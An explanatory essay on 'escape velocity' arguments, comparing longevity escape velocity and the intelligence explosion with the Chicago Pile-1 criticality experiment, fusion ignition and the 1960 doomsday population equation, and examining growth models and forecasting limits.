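# Escape velocity arguments: longevity, the intelligence explosion and automated AI research

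## What an escape velocity argument claims

An escape velocity argument claims that some rate of improvement will pass a critical value, beyond which progress sustains itself. The best known examples concern human ageing and artificial intelligence (AI). People who expect longevity escape velocity (LEV) think that medicine will one day add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes, so that death from old age keeps receding. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI systems will become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which will then do the same. In both cases, a small difference in the rate of improvement would lead to a very different future. Nuclear fission and world population growth are older examples of the same pattern, and their outcomes are already known.

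### The metaphor and its limits

In physics, escape velocity is the minimum speed an unpowered object needs to leave a planet or star and never fall back. A stone thrown upwards loses kinetic energy as it rises. Because gravity weakens with the square of the distance, escaping the Earth takes only a finite amount of energy. Setting the stone's initial kinetic energy equal to that amount gives v = √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth and r the distance from its centre. At the surface, ignoring the air, v is about 11.2 kilometres per second, whatever the stone weighs. The threshold is sharp, since a stone launched slightly too slowly falls back after a long flight, while one launched at 11.6 kilometres per second is still moving at about 3 kilometres per second when it is far away.

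In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) applied the idea to ageing by comparing an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff. Frailty takes the place of gravity, and new therapies take the place of jet propulsion. However, the figure of 11.2 kilometres per second applies only to unpowered objects, such as a thrown stone. A rocket that keeps its engine running can leave the Earth at walking pace. Medicine and research are like that rocket, since they advance only while people work at them. De Grey accepts this in a later account, *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, which Edge published as an excerpt from a 2007 book. There he says that the average rate of improvement has to stay above a threshold, though a lead built up during fast progress can cover a slow period afterwards. Someone who had reached longevity escape velocity would therefore still depend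 on further research, and ageing would catch up if that research stopped for long enough.

The metaphor also needs a counterpart for gravity, which differs from case to case. For ageing, it is partly the death rate, which rises by about 10% with each year of age in the range where most people die. The other part is that the damage left after therapies repair what they can is harder to treat. For AI research, the counterpart is the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, along with any shortage of chips, data or people. These forces may not weaken with progress as gravity weakens with height. In the Edge excerpt, de Grey claims that the climb gets easier the higher one goes, but he also describes damage that becomes more resistant to repair. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, though the word "velocity" makes it easy to assume the answer.

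### Three kinds of threshold

The phrase covers several different conditions, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for another.

A race threshold is the point where improvement outpaces a process that runs at a fixed rate. Someone walking up a down escalator faces one. If the steps descend at 0.5 metres per second, a walker gains ground by climbing at 0.6 but loses it at 0.4. Being near the top doesn't change the speed needed, and anyone who stops is carried down at the same speed from any height.

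LEV is a race of this sort. A person ages a year every year, and reaches LEV if research gives back more than that. Therapies give patients more time, but they don't give researchers more time to develop better therapies, although the usual wording can suggest such a loop. Twenty years pass in the laboratory whether or not a particular patient survives them, and patients don't need to contribute to the research. The essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes the same race from the individual's side, saying that the hoped-for technologies may take longer than one's own lifetime and that prolonging one's life improves the odds of being there for the next stage of science.

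A reproduction threshold is the point where each unit of progress, or each neutron in a chain reaction, produces more than one successor. It requires a feedback loop, in which the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. If 100 people post a chain letter and each letter leads on average to 0.9 more, the rounds shrink to 90, then 81, then 73, and the chain ends after about 1,000 letters. With an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would have more than 11,000. Even at 0.9, the total is ten times the original 100, so feedback can greatly amplify a process without making it self-sustaining.

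A returns threshold is the point above which a process's growth rate rises with its level while all outside inputs stay fixed. A savings account with a constant interest rate and no new deposits sits exactly on this threshold. An account that paid 5% on a balance of £1,000, 6% on £2,000 and 7% on £4,000 would be above it, and each doubling would take less time than the one before. Outside inputs have to stay fixed because a saver who pays in more every month can also see the balance accelerate, even if the interest rate never rises.

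A process can pass a reproduction threshold without passing a returns threshold. The chain letter with 1.1 successors grows by 10% a round and never by more. For AI research, however, the two thresholds can coincide, as they do in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026). The model's reproduction number is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and its critical value is 1. Because the model measures capability on a logarithmic scale, a gain that more than reproduces itself means that the growth rate is rising.

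Burtsev concludes that extra money, chips or researchers speed up progress but don't change the ratio, and this applies well beyond this model. Speed alone therefore doesn't show whether a system has crossed the threshold. A well-funded system can progress quickly while still below it, and growth in a system just above it can look ordinary for some time.

The AI argument, unlike the longevity argument, depends wholly on feedback. If AI systems contributed nothing to AI research, progress would go only as fast as people, money and chips allowed. But finding a feedback loop shows little, because most technologies arguably take part in one, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define self-sustaining acceleration more strictly, as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside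 inputs. They add that the process in the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument, in which machines design ever better machines, need not produce such acceleration if ideas become harder to find.

### The growth equation

One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = c × A^p

Here A is the level of whatever is improving, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, c sets the initial speed, and the exponent p determines how strongly the present level affects the next gain. Economists call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1%. If p = 0.8, a 1% higher level raises the yearly gain by about 0.8%. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so two links with elasticities of 0.5 and 0.8 have a combined elasticity of 0.4, and one low elasticity can make the elasticity of the whole loop low.

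When p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the yearly gain, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When p equals 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A grows. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same division for AI, with the exponential case as the narrow boundary between progress that slows down and acceleration that sustains itself. Diminishing returns push p down, because each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues also report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1 when research labour stays fixed, and steady growth has required more and more research effort.

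Suppose that A starts at 1 and c is 0.1, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the exponent.

| Years from the start | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After five years the highest and lowest curves differ by about 5%, and a small error in measuring A would hide the difference. After ten years the gap is still less than 25%, so the three curves look much alike at roughly the time somebody would want the forecast. By year 25 the highest is four times the lowest, and at year 50 the curve for p = 1.2 is no longer defined.

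The infinity arises because each doubling takes less time than the last. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 6.5 years and each later one takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 50 years. The twenty-first doubling would take five months and the forty-first about nine days. Hardly anyone believes a real process would continue like this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such an infinity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must break down before that date and something it left out must take over.

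One thing the equation may leave out is the time each trip round the loop takes. The same paper gives the example of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. Designing and training a new AI system can take months. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of loops fit in before a given date, so growth cannot reach infinity by then, however much each loop adds. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, so an explosion in the ordinary sense remains possible.

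Forecasts are very sensitive to the exponent p, which makes it hard to use. Anders Sandberg's survey of earlier models, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. A forecaster would therefore have to tell an exponent of 0.95 from one of 1.05, using measures of AI capability that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as rough and noisy. The exponent may also change over time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations of systems do not imply sustained acceleration, since diminishing returns, limited computing power and the resources needed to check results may slow later gains.

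### S-curves

Growth in the real world usually meets a limit. An S-curve rises faster and faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The standard version, the logistic curve, follows dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/L), where k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While A is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. A ceiling is a stronger restriction than diminishing returns. With p = 0.8, A eventually passes every level, though more and more slowly, whereas a logistic curve never passes L. Some ceilings are easy to see in advance. For example, software that runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

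In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that the early part of an S-curve reveals a good deal about its growth rate but almost nothing about its ceiling. They construct a family of curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their final height. Even unlimited, perfect early measurements of these curves could not distinguish a low ceiling from one ten times higher. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the actual turning point arrived.

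Forecasting a slowdown is therefore risky in much the same way as forecasting a take-off. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and so did the number of papers announcing an imminent peak. A July 2020 study forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. Fourteen months later, Sandberg and colleagues counted at least ten times as many cases.

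A recent example comes from AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and took the growth to be exponential. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and put the inflection point in June 2025, eight months earlier. They granted that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. METR kept adding new models to its chart until May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reproduces the chart while criticising it, still describes the rise as exponential up to the last point, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This counts against an inflection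 point in mid-2025, but does not settle whether there is a ceiling further up.

Ge and colleagues also make a suggestion that could still be right even though that date was wrong. They prove that multiplying several S-curves, staggered in time, gives nearly exponential growth until the last curve flattens. On this view, AI improved first through larger models and more data, and then through training models to reason step by step. Each advance was limited, but together they looked like a steady trend. If that is right, the trend is again like the rocket rather than the stone, because it continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

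### What to ask of each case

An escape velocity argument is therefore incomplete until someone identifies the loop or, if there is no loop, the race and the clock. It also needs an account of what opposes the progress and whether that opposition weakens or strengthens as progress continues. It should state whether anyone has measured the critical quantity itself, such as the number of successors per unit or the exponent p, or only the speed of progress, which can be high on either side of a threshold. Where enough time has passed to tell, it should also include what happened.

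## Nuclear fission and fusion: thresholds measured before they were crossed

Physicists could locate nuclear fission's reproduction threshold by taking measurements below it. When the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his group crossed the threshold in Chicago on 2 December 1942, they already knew its position to within about one layer of bricks. Nine years earlier, the world's leading nuclear physicist had dismissed the idea of atomic power.

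### From "moonshine" to fission

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the full sentence, which limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and the knowledge of the day. Those means were particle accelerators, which Rutherford's colleagues had used in 1932 to split lithium nuclei with protons. A one-million-volt proton that hit a nucleus released about 17 times its own energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit, so the misses used far more energy than the hits released. Rutherford's arithmetic was right. An accelerator has no feedback loop, because every reaction needs a new proton from the machine.

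Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, was bothered by the remark and thought of a reaction that would supply its own projectiles. If some element released two neutrons (uncharged particles found in the nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know of such an element, though he wrongly suspected beryllium, and in 1934 he filed a patent that he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In the last days of 1938, having ruled out another candidate, indium, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Badash and colleagues recount that Szilard cabled London a month after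 his request to say that the Admiralty should disregard the letter.

Experiments in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 found an average of 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission (the correct figure is about 2.5). A neutron could therefore have more than one successor if enough of the new neutrons split other nuclei. Fermi was sceptical at first. His first response to Szilard's idea was "Nuts!", and when pressed he put the chance at 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk.

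### The multiplication factor

The project depended on one number, the multiplication factor k. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of 1945, defines k as the ratio of new neutrons to the neutrons originally present. If 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, k is 1.05. The reproduction threshold is k = 1.

Fission adds neutrons, and several processes remove them. Some neutrons escape through the surface. Uranium-238, which makes up 99.3% of natural uranium, absorbs others without splitting, and graphite and impurities absorb more. Slow neutrons are best at splitting the rare isotope uranium-235, so Fermi's group embedded the uranium in graphite, which slows neutrons down. They put the uranium in separate lumps because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons most strongly at certain intermediate speeds, and with lumps many neutrons pass through those speeds inside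 the graphite, away from the uranium.

A larger structure loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it has less surface for its volume. The physicists therefore worked out k for an infinitely large "pile", their name for a stack of graphite and uranium. If that value was above 1, a large enough finite pile would have an effective k of 1 even after losing neutrons through its surface.

### Measuring k in piles too small to run

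To find k without building a full pile, Fermi's group put a neutron source near the bottom of a small one and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. The calculation in Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, comes to:

k ≈ 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the effective width of the pile, b is the height over which the neutron intensity falls by a factor of about 2.7, and L measures how far a neutron typically travels before it is absorbed. In one test pile a was 257 centimetres. If k had been exactly 1, leakage through the sides alone would have made b about 58 centimetres. The group measured 64.5, so the neutron intensity was falling more slowly than it would from leakage alone, which meant that fission was adding more neutrons than absorption removed. Taking L² as 666 square centimetres gives a k of 1.039.

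Earlier results had been much worse. Smyth writes that in the autumn of 1941 everyone agreed that purer materials would raise k, but nobody could be certain that it would pass 1.

| Date | Materials | k for an infinitely large pile |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Uranium oxide with 2–5% impurities | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with under 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
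| Later in 1942 | Purified oxide, ordinary-grade graphite | 1.032 |
| Later in 1942 | Purified oxide, better graphite | 1.039 |
| Later in 1942 | Uranium metal, best graphite | 1.07 |

Chemists and manufacturers produced most of this rise. A St. Louis chemical works purified oxide at 30 tons a month, and two carbon companies learned to make graphite that absorbed about 20% fewer neutrons. The group built about thirty of these small piles.

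### The approach to layer 56

The team built the full pile layer by layer in a squash court under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, and a pile below the threshold multiplies them, like the chain letter with 0.9 successors. With an effective k of 0.99, the total number of neutrons is 100 times the number first emitted, and with 0.999 it is 1,000 times. As k approaches 1, the neutron intensity grows without limit, so it is easier to plot its inverse, which falls toward zero.

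Every night the crew left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading, to allow for the pile's growing size. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36, 70 at layer 45 and 9.5 at layer 54, and would reach zero at the critical point. A straight line through the values for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53. A line through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi places the critical point. The forecast improved as the pile grew. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) claims that Fermi could name the point "almost to the exact brick" days before the test.

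The design estimates had been less accurate. According to Smyth, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height given in the most cautious estimate. Fermi concluded that the small piles had given values of k about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. The crew had put strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into the pile well before it reached the critical layer, so a chain reaction could not start by accident.

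They stopped at layer 57. On 2 December a young physicist, George Weil, pulled out the last control rod in stages. Each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. After the final pull, in mid-afternoon, it kept rising. With all the cadmium out, the effective k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. The day before, according to the U.S. Department of Energy history, General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, had authorised the Hanford plant, which would make plutonium in much larger piles.

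### Why the rise was slow

With a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons grows by 0.06% per generation, so doubling takes about 1,150 generations. In a graphite pile, a neutron released at the moment of fission causes the next fission in roughly a thousandth of a second. If every neutron were released at that moment, the Chicago pile would have doubled its output in little more than a second.

However, the fragments of a split nucleus release some neutrons later. Smyth reports measurements in which about 1% of neutrons were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second, and about 0.7% by as much as a minute. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to nearly a tenth of a second, and the doubling time to more than a minute. Close to the threshold, the pile's intensity grew even more slowly. Fermi found that with one control strip a centimetre past the critical position,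 the intensity took about four hours to grow by a factor of 2.7. An operator could hold it steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then.

This protection fails if k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, because the immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction without the late ones. At a k of 1.02, the output would double about twenty times a second. The reaction grows whenever k is above 1, at a speed that depends on the margin above 1 and the length of a generation.

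### Fusion: a known threshold and a missed date

Fusion, the merging of light nuclei, also has a threshold that physicists can calculate. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and release a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and can heat the fuel around it, which then fuses faster. The fuel ignites when this heating exceeds the rate at which it loses heat. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the energy balance that a fusion reactor needs. His criterion is now commonly stated as a minimum for the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. For deuterium and tritium at about 150 million degrees, this minimum is about 3 × 10²¹, with density in particles per cubic metre, temperature in thousands of electron volts and time in seconds.

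Physicists could use this figure to calculate how far they were from ignition, but not how long it would take to get there. The US National Ignition Campaign, which used the lasers of the National Ignition Facility in California to crush small capsules of fuel, aimed for ignition by the end of September 2012. Simulations had suggested that ignition was within reach. When the deadline passed, the best shots had released a few kilojoules from laser pulses of well over a megajoule, partly because the capsules did not collapse as evenly as in the simulations. The facility first met a version of Lawson's criterion in August 2021, but attempts to repeat that shot produced about half as much energy or less.

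On 5 December 2022, 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first time a shot had passed the threshold of releasing more energy than the lasers delivered. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light, so the installation got back about 1% of the energy it used. By April 2025 the best shot had reached 8.6 megajoules, still less than 3% of that 300 megajoules, so a power station built the same way would have been far from breaking even.

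### The pile as an analogy for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that self-improving AI could advance very suddenly, uses the Chicago pile as an example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He argues that a process can repeat the same steps and still change its behaviour abruptly. A brick or so, or twelve inches of control rod, separates a pile with a k of 0.9994, where a reaction dies away, from one with a k of 1.0006, where it grows. Yudkowsky has the intensity doubling every two minutes, while Fermi gives about one minute. The comparison is easy to confuse with the leap in explosive power from TNT to the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* separates the two and explains that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a single pile, in which little happens until it reaches critical mass.

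Fermi's readings qualify that last claim. Between layers 15 and 54, while the pile was still below the threshold, the neutron intensity at its centre rose almost 300-fold, so the change would have seemed sudden only to someone without a detector. The example shows that steady, gradual work can carry a system over a sharp threshold, but it can't show whether AI research has such a threshold or where it would be.

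Physicists had a theory of k for uranium and could measure it before reaching the threshold. The value for an infinitely large pile depends on the materials and their arrangement, so they could determine it from a small pile. The nearest counterpart for AI is Burtsev's reproduction number, which depends on how quickly further research gets harder. That rate could change with systems nobody has built yet, so a measurement on today's systems might not apply to them.

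*Why AI may not foom* objects that the pile is a poor guide to how long self-improvement would take. The delayed neutrons support this objection, since they made up fewer than one neutron in fifty but lengthened the reaction's doubling time from a second to a minute. Long training runs could similarly slow an AI self-improvement loop that is above the threshold.

The pile also differs from AI research in that its multiplication factor, k, stayed almost constant while the neutron intensity rose exponentially. Fermi's neutrons multiplied, but they did not make the graphite any purer. An AI that improved AI research would change its own multiplication factor, which might rise as the systems got better or fall as the easy improvements ran out. The pile is therefore a model of a reproduction threshold, but it provides little evidence about whether AI would also pass a returns threshold.

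*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses the pile to make a point about safety. Fermi understood his reaction and ran it at very low power. The essay argues that if some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could pour in the emergency cadmium, there would now be an exclusion zone in Chicago. Its example of such a surprise is Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would not contribute to the explosion. The argument requires only that AI developers understand AI less well than Fermi understood his pile, not that AI behave like uranium. Even Fermi's estimates of k from small test piles were off by at least five times the final margin of 0.0006, and he found out in time because his crew took a reading every morning.

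## World population and the infinity predicted for November 2026

In 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois proposed that human populations grow faster in percentage terms as they get larger, unlike the neutrons in the Chicago pile, whose multiplication factor stayed almost constant. That would put population above a returns threshold and make its growth hyperbolic. Their formula matched about two thousand years of population estimates and reached infinity in November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

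### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They then looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors and arrived at:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives about 64, so the formula gives a population of 2.8 billion. The United Nations (UN) now estimates it at 3.0 billion. The gap is about 7%, the same as the typical error von Foerster and colleagues reported for the whole series.

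Under this formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before November 2026. The doubling that began in 1960 should have taken 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

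World population doubled the first time as predicted but has not doubled again. *All countries*, a table by the French demographic institute INED based on UN projections, gives a 2026 population of 8.30 billion, growing by 0.83% a year.

The exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, 13 November, which is where the fraction 0.87 of a year falls. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. The forecast is wrong even with that margin, because the formula still gives about 31 billion people for 2026 if the date of infinity moves to the late end of the range, in 2032, and the other constants stay the same.

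It is less clear how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did, and he knew that societies regulate themselves in ways past data can't reveal. Von Foerster's paper supports much of this. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady. But it also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population growth for at least three more generations.

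One of the paper's arguments for trusting the curve was that forecasts made with it would have improved over time. With the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about ten years. This resembles Fermi's forecasts for the pile, which also narrowed as he approached the critical layer. But most of the narrowing comes from having less time left, and relative to that time the forecasts improved only modestly in over a thousand years. Charlemagne's error would have been about a quarter of the 1,200 years remaining, Elizabeth's about a quarter of some 430, and Napoleon's about a seventh of 220. The 1960 error was also about a seventh of the time remaining.

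Von Foerster and colleagues also extrapolated their formula backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They took this to mean that the formula's assumptions fail for creatures that cannot communicate, but it also shows that a curve can fit one period very well and give absurd results outside it.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

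Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The simplest version of this assumption produces a logistic population curve. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. They argued that people who can communicate form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is a stronger player, so the growth rate should rise with the population. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, a mathematician's account, gives the simpler explanation that people, unlike bacteria, can think.

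The feedback loop can run through ideas. More people produce more inventions, which increase the supply of food and other goods, which in turn supports more people. The 1960 paper tested only the shape of the population curve, not this loop. It left open whether humanity had invented the technology to feed itself or had produced enough people to master its technology.

The economist Michael Kremer turned the loop into a model with separate links in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The first link is production:

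Y = A × P^α

Y is total output, A is the level of technology and P is the population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra farmer adds less output than the one before. The second link comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until it uses up any gain in living standards. If income per person always returns to the same subsistence level, technology alone determines how many people the land can support. For example, if α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

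The third link is research. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention without using it up. A population twice as large then improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. Since technology sets the population, the population's percentage growth rate also doubles. This gives an exponent p of 2 in the growth equation dA/dt = c × A^p, and the 1960 fit implies 2.01.

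Kremer compared population growth rates with population levels back to one million BC and found them roughly proportional for most of that time. This was another curve fit, though over a longer period. His other test examined the mechanism more directly. When the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated several groups of people with similar technology. If people are the source of ideas, the larger land masses, which could hold more people, should have advanced faster and ended up more densely populated.

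That was broadly the case by 1500, just after Columbus. Kremer estimated about 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania had a few thousand people with very simple tools. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, the inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

This ranking is better evidence for the loop than a smooth curve is, because a trend that only happened to look hyperbolic would give no reason to expect it. But there are only five cases, and the land masses differed in more than size. The Old World had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and much of Australia is desert. The bottom of the ranking is uncertain because Kremer's range for Tasmania's density overlaps with his figure for Australia. Many later estimates for the Americas are around four times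 his, but even those would put the Americas at roughly a third of the Old World's density.

### The link that broke

World population growth peaked in 1963 at 2.3% a year and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data (2025). The peak came three years after the doomsday paper, but the paper's formula seemed accurate for another thirty years.

In 1963 the formula predicted growth of only about 1.5% a year. The real rate was higher because medicine, sanitation and better food had cut death rates quickly while birth rates stayed high. Demographers call the full sequence, in which death rates fall first and birth rates fall later, the demographic transition. Population grows unusually fast between the two declines. Growth could exceed the formula's prediction only for a while, because death rates can fall a long way only once.

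By the late 1970s the formula's growth rate had overtaken the real one, but the population had been ahead of the formula and took time to lose that lead. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes a 1987 one in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the world was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose its accuracy around 1993. Anyone who checked only the total population would therefore have missed the slowdown for three decades, though it had appeared much sooner in the growth rate and especially the birth rate.

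Kremer's loop stopped working when the birth rate fell. Women had about five children on average until the late 1960s, and Our World in Data reports that the figure has since halved. INED's table gives 2.23 for 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted their peoplo-stat to reduce families to "just a little above two children", and had listed heavy taxes on larger families among the proposals for doing so. Some governments did use coercion, most notoriously China's, but fertility also fell in countries that never tried it. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

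Average income per person has roughly tripled since 1960, which could not have happened in a Malthusian world, where extra people would have absorbed the gain. Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) reports that yearly births fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025 without slowing economic growth. People kept producing ideas and those ideas kept raising output, partly because a growing share of people worked in research, but the extra output no longer led to more births. When that happens, the elasticity of the whole loop falls to zero, however strong the other links are. A fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this by letting population growth fall once incomes are high enough.

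Rising incomes don't seem to fully explain the fall in births, although richer countries did have smaller families first. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), find that most of the recent fall has taken place in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They examined 236 countries since 1950 and conclude that none of the usual explanations can account for this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none.

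They also think that humanity has probably fallen below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056. The UN (2024) projects a peak of 10.3 billion about thirty years later. Neither forecast includes a return of the old feedback loop. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) found no case in which the number of children born to each generation of women fell to a low level and later recovered.

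The slowdown in population growth was largely foreseeable in 1960, and Our World in Data stresses that demographers did predict it. French birth rates had been falling since the late eighteenth century, and by the 1950s demographers had described the transition in detail. In 1958 the UN projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, close to the actual 6.2 billion. These forecasters studied births and deaths separately, country by country, as Fermi's group had studied how many neutrons each material absorbed. Von Foerster and colleagues fit the distant past much better, but they used only the total population, which could hide changes in birth or death rates.

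### One smooth curve or a few jumps

This account has assumed that the loop ran for thousands of years before it broke, which is also disputed. If growth accelerated smoothly, a single law may have been at work, and it would make sense to ask whether something could restart the loop. But there may have been no such law if growth was nearly constant for long periods and changed abruptly a few times.

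The economist Robin Hanson took the second view in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, about every 900 years among farmers, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. In each period, output grew by a factor of a few hundred before a much faster period began.

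Hanson's series suggests that another jump might come, after which the economy would double in days or weeks, but it doesn't run to infinity. He called this weak evidence, and it can hardly be stronger with only two transitions in the series. Unlike a hyperbola, a pattern of jumps doesn't give a date. It also doesn't explain what causes the jumps.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the data behind the smooth curve. He argued that estimates of ancient populations are often little better than guesses, and that the acceleration of the last few centuries dominates the statistical tests. Slow, uneven growth followed by one great change, the Industrial Revolution, may fit the record about as well as a single law for all of history.

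In Kremer's own figures, the population rises from about 5 million in 5000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or 0.07% a year, but then to only 265 million by the year 1000, or 0.04% a year. According to the model, growth should have been faster in the second period because there were far more people. Plagues and the collapse of empires may explain the shortfall, but the smooth curve is less impressive if the theory has to make an exception for a thousand years.

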